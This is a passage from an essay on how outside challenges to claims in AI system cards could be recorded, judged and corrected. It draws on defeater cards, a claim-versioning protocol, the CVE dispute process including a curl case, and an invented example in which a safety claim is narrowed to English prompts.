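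One of their examples concerns the claim that a drone reliably detects other aircraft when it flies beyond its operator's sight. The safety case assumes that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. The defeater is that the sensors can disagree in glare or partial cloud, so that the drone alternates between "avoid" and "ignore". According to the card, this delayed the drone's evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights. Engineers could reduce the problem by keeping the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but this isn't possible on every aircraft, and the status is still "open".

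With this much detail, readers can also question the defeater. The card describes delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaking a two-second limit, but a 1.6-second delay would not break it.

Gohar and colleagues designed the cards for physical systems, but METR's objection to the survey would fit on one. METR's severity scale grades how much an objection matters, and a status would add whether anyone had dealt with it. The available statuses would need some changes, though, because a developer that marked a challenge to its system card as "mitigated" might have fixed the model and left a false sentence in the system card, or corrected the sentence and left the model as it was. A card for published claims would need one status for a fixed model and another for a corrected sentence.

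The format also can't make a developer honest. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which someone documents many minor doubts and leaves out a serious one. Letting outsiders file their own cards would help. Some of those cards would be frivolous, but they should be easier to dismiss if every challenger has to give a reason and state the assumptions behind it. So far, the only evidence for the format is examples that Gohar and colleagues wrote themselves. They leave user studies for later.

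### Keeping the old version and the correction

When a developer changes a claim, readers need to see the old and new wording and the reason for the change. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for keeping such records. The protocol is meant for anything published with AI's help, such as a scientific paper or a news report, but it would also suit a system card.

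If someone edits a claim after a manager approves it, the evidence and the approval still refer to the old wording, so the new claim looks better supported than it is. To prevent this, the protocol has a computer calculate a fingerprint from the claim, its evidence, its test runs and other details. The manager's approval applies only to that fingerprint. A meaningful edit produces a new fingerprint, and somebody has to approve the claim again.

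Before publication, the record must pass six checks, which cover the evidence, the test runs, what the publisher measured, the approval, the page readers will see and the history of changes. Each check results in "pass", "fail" or "cannot verify", and a pass on one can't make up for a failure on another. For example, a valid signature doesn't count as evidence that anyone ran a test. If the publisher has not measured something that the rules cover, it must record "not measured" rather than leave the field blank.

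After publication, nobody may overwrite the record. Each challenge, resolution, correction, replacement or withdrawal becomes a new entry, linked to the version it concerns and to earlier entries, so readers can get from an old claim to its correction and back. The page must also show the claim's current status, or a notice that nobody can establish it.

With such links, anyone who looked up the weapons rating in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report would have found the August correction next to it. The protocol doesn't update downloaded copies, so one saved in March would still lack the correction.

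Tiltack and colleagues state that the protocol does not determine "truth, scientific validity, legal admissibility, or reader comprehension". A false claim can pass every check if the manager approves it. The protocol also cannot establish that a history is complete, so a developer that never records its critics' complaints could have a history that shows none. Outsiders would need a way to add a challenge without the developer's permission.

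The protocol is still a research proposal, and the team has not evaluated it in real use. They tested its logic on simplified computer models of the publication process, which behaved as expected in 110,764 permitted states and 76 deliberately unsafe setups. A developer could get most of the benefit more simply by keeping every version of a card online at a permanent address and putting a link to each correction beside the old claim.

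### How the CVE system handles disputes

Nearly 500 organisations, many of them software makers, can add a vulnerability to the CVE catalogue by issuing a number for it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the organisation most closely responsible for a product, usually its maker, the first chance to decide whether to issue one. If a vulnerability is already public and that organisation refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide instead. If it confirms the vulnerability, it has 72 more hours to get another organisation to issue the number.

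In the CVE programme, anyone may dispute a decision or the contents of an entry. An entry can carry a "disputed" tag, which must come with an explanation, and programme members must show both whenever they display the entry. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, notes from the programme's We Speak CVE podcast. VulDB, a vulnerability database that issues CVE numbers, also adds the challenger's reasons to the public entry.

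If an organisation can't decide after a reasonable effort whether to issue a CVE number, it should issue one so that people can at least discuss the problem. The equivalent for a system card would be to mark a claim as disputed when in doubt. A system card contains the maker's own claims and outsiders object to them, whereas a CVE entry alleges a fault and the maker often objects.

Disputes over existing entries are rare. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted them in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). Of about 40,000 entries labelled 2025, 120 were tagged as disputed in January 2026, and the programme had rejected another 18 after a dispute, compared with 82 for 2024. Beardsley suggests that most entries may be fine, or that the process may be so laborious that few people bother. The count leaves out disputes over a maker's refusal to issue a number, because there is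 no entry to tag.

One such dispute involved curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer gives one side of it in daniel.haxx.se's *a CVE dispute*. curl could wrongly accept a website's security certificate if the site's name began with a dot, which the internet's normal address system doesn't allow. The curl team fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to issue a CVE number, because an attack would have required several very unlikely conditions. The person who reported the bug appealed to MITRE, the nonprofit at the top of this branch of the CVE system.

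MITRE contacted curl about the case on 10 February 2026, asked for its reasons again in May and June, and got much the same answer each time. On 24 June it ruled in curl's favour, quoting curl's explanation and agreeing with it but adding no analysis of its own. The CVE Program had revised its dispute policy in July 2025 after people complained that the process felt like a "black box", as its *CVE Announce* (2025) acknowledged. The curl case suggests that the revision did not make the process quick or the reasoning much clearer.

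Software makers don't always win these disputes. CVE Board minutes describe a case in which a second organisation sided with a researcher against a software maker, and published the entry after MITRE got the two sides talking.

### Who should judge

A developer can judge a challenge to its own card quickly, because it has the model, the test data and the people who ran the test. But it also has the most to lose if the challenge succeeds. OLMo's developer helped judge the reports at DEF CON and was fairly generous, but it wasn't selling the model. The curl team has a similar role in the CVE system, and its lead developer welcomed the power to prevent "bogus CVEs". A developer's ruling is good enough for typos and errors the developer admits, but its rejection of a serious challenge should not be final.

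An independent panel would be fairer if the challenged developer did not choose or pay its members. The panel would need access to the model and the test data. It would also need a deadline and a duty to explain its decisions, or it could repeat MITRE's poor handling of the curl case. Because the panel would be expensive, it should hear only appeals on claims that affect safety or an important purchase.

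A regulator can demand answers, as California's attorney general did with OpenAI, and punish a developer that refuses. But a regulator can act only on a possible breach of the law, and may settle without establishing the facts, as Texas did with Pieces. Regulators are best suited to cases where a developer seems to have misled people or refuses to cooperate with a panel.

The last option is to have no judge and show readers both sides. Members of the CVE Board (2025) discussed this for permanently disputed entries. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision. Others thought it more useful to show both views and let users decide according to their own circumstances.

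Showing both sides works well when the parties agree on the facts but not on what matters. Epic and the University of Michigan, for instance, used different definitions of sepsis, and a hospital could choose the one closer to its needs. Showing both sides is a poor way to handle a question that a new test could settle, because few customers can measure a model's error rate themselves, and they learn little from a permanent notice that two parties disagree about it.

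For most claims, the best way to handle challenges would resemble CVE's. The developer would answer first, by a deadline, and the card would show both views in the meantime. If the challenger was not satisfied, a panel would decide.

### An invented claim from version 1.0 to version 1.1

This invented case continues the earlier example of Assistant 2.1, whose card counted six or more violations in 200 random draws from set S as evidence against the claimed maximum of 1%. A challenger finds nine. If the true rate were 1%, nine or more would occur only about 0.02% of the time. Eight of the nine prompts are not in English.

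| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 1.0, 3 March: "At most 1% of answers to prompts drawn at random from set S violate the policy" |
| Challenge | 10 April: nine violations in 200 random draws, with the prompts, settings, answers and gradings |
| Status | "Received" on 10 April, "disputed" from 14 April |
| Developer's reply | Due 14 May, arrived 6 May: the challenger's graders relied on poor translations |
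| New evidence | Panel's test of 2,000 fresh random draws, with native speakers as graders: 52 violations (2.6%) |
| Ruling | 12 June: false for set S as a whole, supported for prompts in English |
| Outcome | Narrowed |
| Correction | Version 1.1, 19 June: "At most 1% of answers to English prompts drawn at random from set S violate the policy. In other languages, the measured rate was 11%" |
| Links | Version 1.0, challenge, reply, ruling and version 1.1 |

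If the developer had missed the deadline, the panel would have gone ahead without its reply. A month is much longer than the 72 hours that CVE allows, but the developer may need to repeat a test and find graders for several languages.

Before its own test, the panel announced that 30 or more violations would refute the claim. If the true rate were exactly 1%, a count that high would occur only about 2% of the time. Of the 52 violations, 8 were among 1,600 English prompts (0.5%) and 44 among 400 prompts in other languages (11%). The 95% confidence interval for English runs from about 0.2% to just under 1%, so the narrower claim is well supported. The challenger's sample had suggested the difference between languages, so the panel needed fresh prompts to test it fairly.

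Version 1.1 includes the 11% figure because, without it, the developer could make a false claim true by quietly leaving out the people for whom the model works badly.

The case could also have ended in other ways.

| Outcome for the claim | What would lead to it | What readers would see |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld | Fewer than 30 violations in the panel's test | The original wording, with a link to the challenge |
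| Narrowed | Too many violations overall, but few in English | The new wording, the figure for other languages and a link to version 1.0 |
| Withdrawn | Too many violations in every language | The original wording, crossed out, with the reason |
| Unresolved | The graders can't agree on what violates the policy | The original wording, marked "disputed", with both arguments |

These labels have to describe the claim, because "upheld" could otherwise mean that the challenge succeeded. A claim the panel upholds may still be slightly wrong. If the true rate were 1.2%, the claim would pass the panel's test almost nine times out of ten.

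### Secret evidence

If the developer had kept set S secret so that nobody could train a model on it, the panel could have drawn the prompts itself and published only the counts, the method and the reason for withholding the prompts. Similarly, an organisation that issues CVE numbers may restrict access to additional information, but basic information about the vulnerability must be available to everyone without a login.

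The developer could also publish a fingerprint of set S with version 1.0. This would reveal none of the prompts, but the panel could use it to confirm that the developer had not swapped in easier ones after the challenge. If the developer refused to show set S even to the panel, it should have to withdraw the claim, because otherwise it could win any dispute by withholding the evidence.

A challenger's evidence can itself be dangerous, such as a reliable way to get a model's help with a biological weapon. The public record could show the challenge immediately, with the details kept secret until the developer had fixed the problem, as Longpre and Appel propose for sensitive flaws. The details would need separate, secure storage, because Tiltack and colleagues' protocol has no encryption or access controls. They also warn that a permanent history can itself expose sensitive relationships.

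### Nuisance challenges

AI makes it easy to write a weak challenge that looks serious. The curl project stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after a flood of AI-written ones that seemed plausible at first, according to JFrog's *Vulnerability or not a Vulnerability* (2026). A bad report can also waste other people's time. curl's lead developer estimates that the software has about thirty billion installations, so each new CVE entry creates work for security teams around the world. An undeserved "disputed" label on a system card could similarly lead customers to reject a good model.

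A contributor to an Openwall-hosted mailing list (2025) found it confusing to issue a CVE number only for someone to dispute or reject it later. The contributor suggested a separate stage for problems that people should know about but that don't deserve a full entry. The CVE Board has also discussed asking for stronger evidence and using a label, separate from "disputed", to show whether anyone has validated a report.

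In the invented case, this screening happens between 10 and 14 April, while the challenge is marked "received". Somebody checks that the challenger has quoted a real claim, drawn the prompts at random and attached the gradings, but doesn't decide who is right. A challenge based on six hand-picked prompts would fail this check. Repeated challenges to the same claim would join the existing case, so the panel would have to run only one new test.

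The panel's staff should do this check, not the developer. If the developer does the check, it should at least publish a list of the challenges it turned away, with its reasons.

### Models replaced before a ruling

Suppose the developer had replaced Assistant 2.1 with Assistant 2.2 on 20 May, three weeks before the ruling. Developers would often replace frontier models before a ruling, since even METR's review of one section of a risk report took nine weeks.

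The dispute might still matter to customers, even if the developer argued that it no longer did. Some may still be using Assistant 2.1, and others may want to know whether the developer's last claim was true before they believe a new one. Similarly, under CVE's rules, organisations should still issue numbers for vulnerabilities in products that no longer receive fixes, and must label the entries accordingly.

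However, people can keep a copy of an old program, whereas nobody outside the company can run a hosted model after the developer switches it off. The developer should therefore keep Assistant 2.1 available to the panel until the ruling. If it doesn't, the panel should decide based on the challenger's saved answers, and the developer should not be able to object that nobody can repeat the test.

The ruling would apply only to Assistant 2.1, since Assistant 2.2 might handle other languages better. But if the card for Assistant 2.2 repeated the claim, it should link to the dispute until the developer had tested the new model in those languages.
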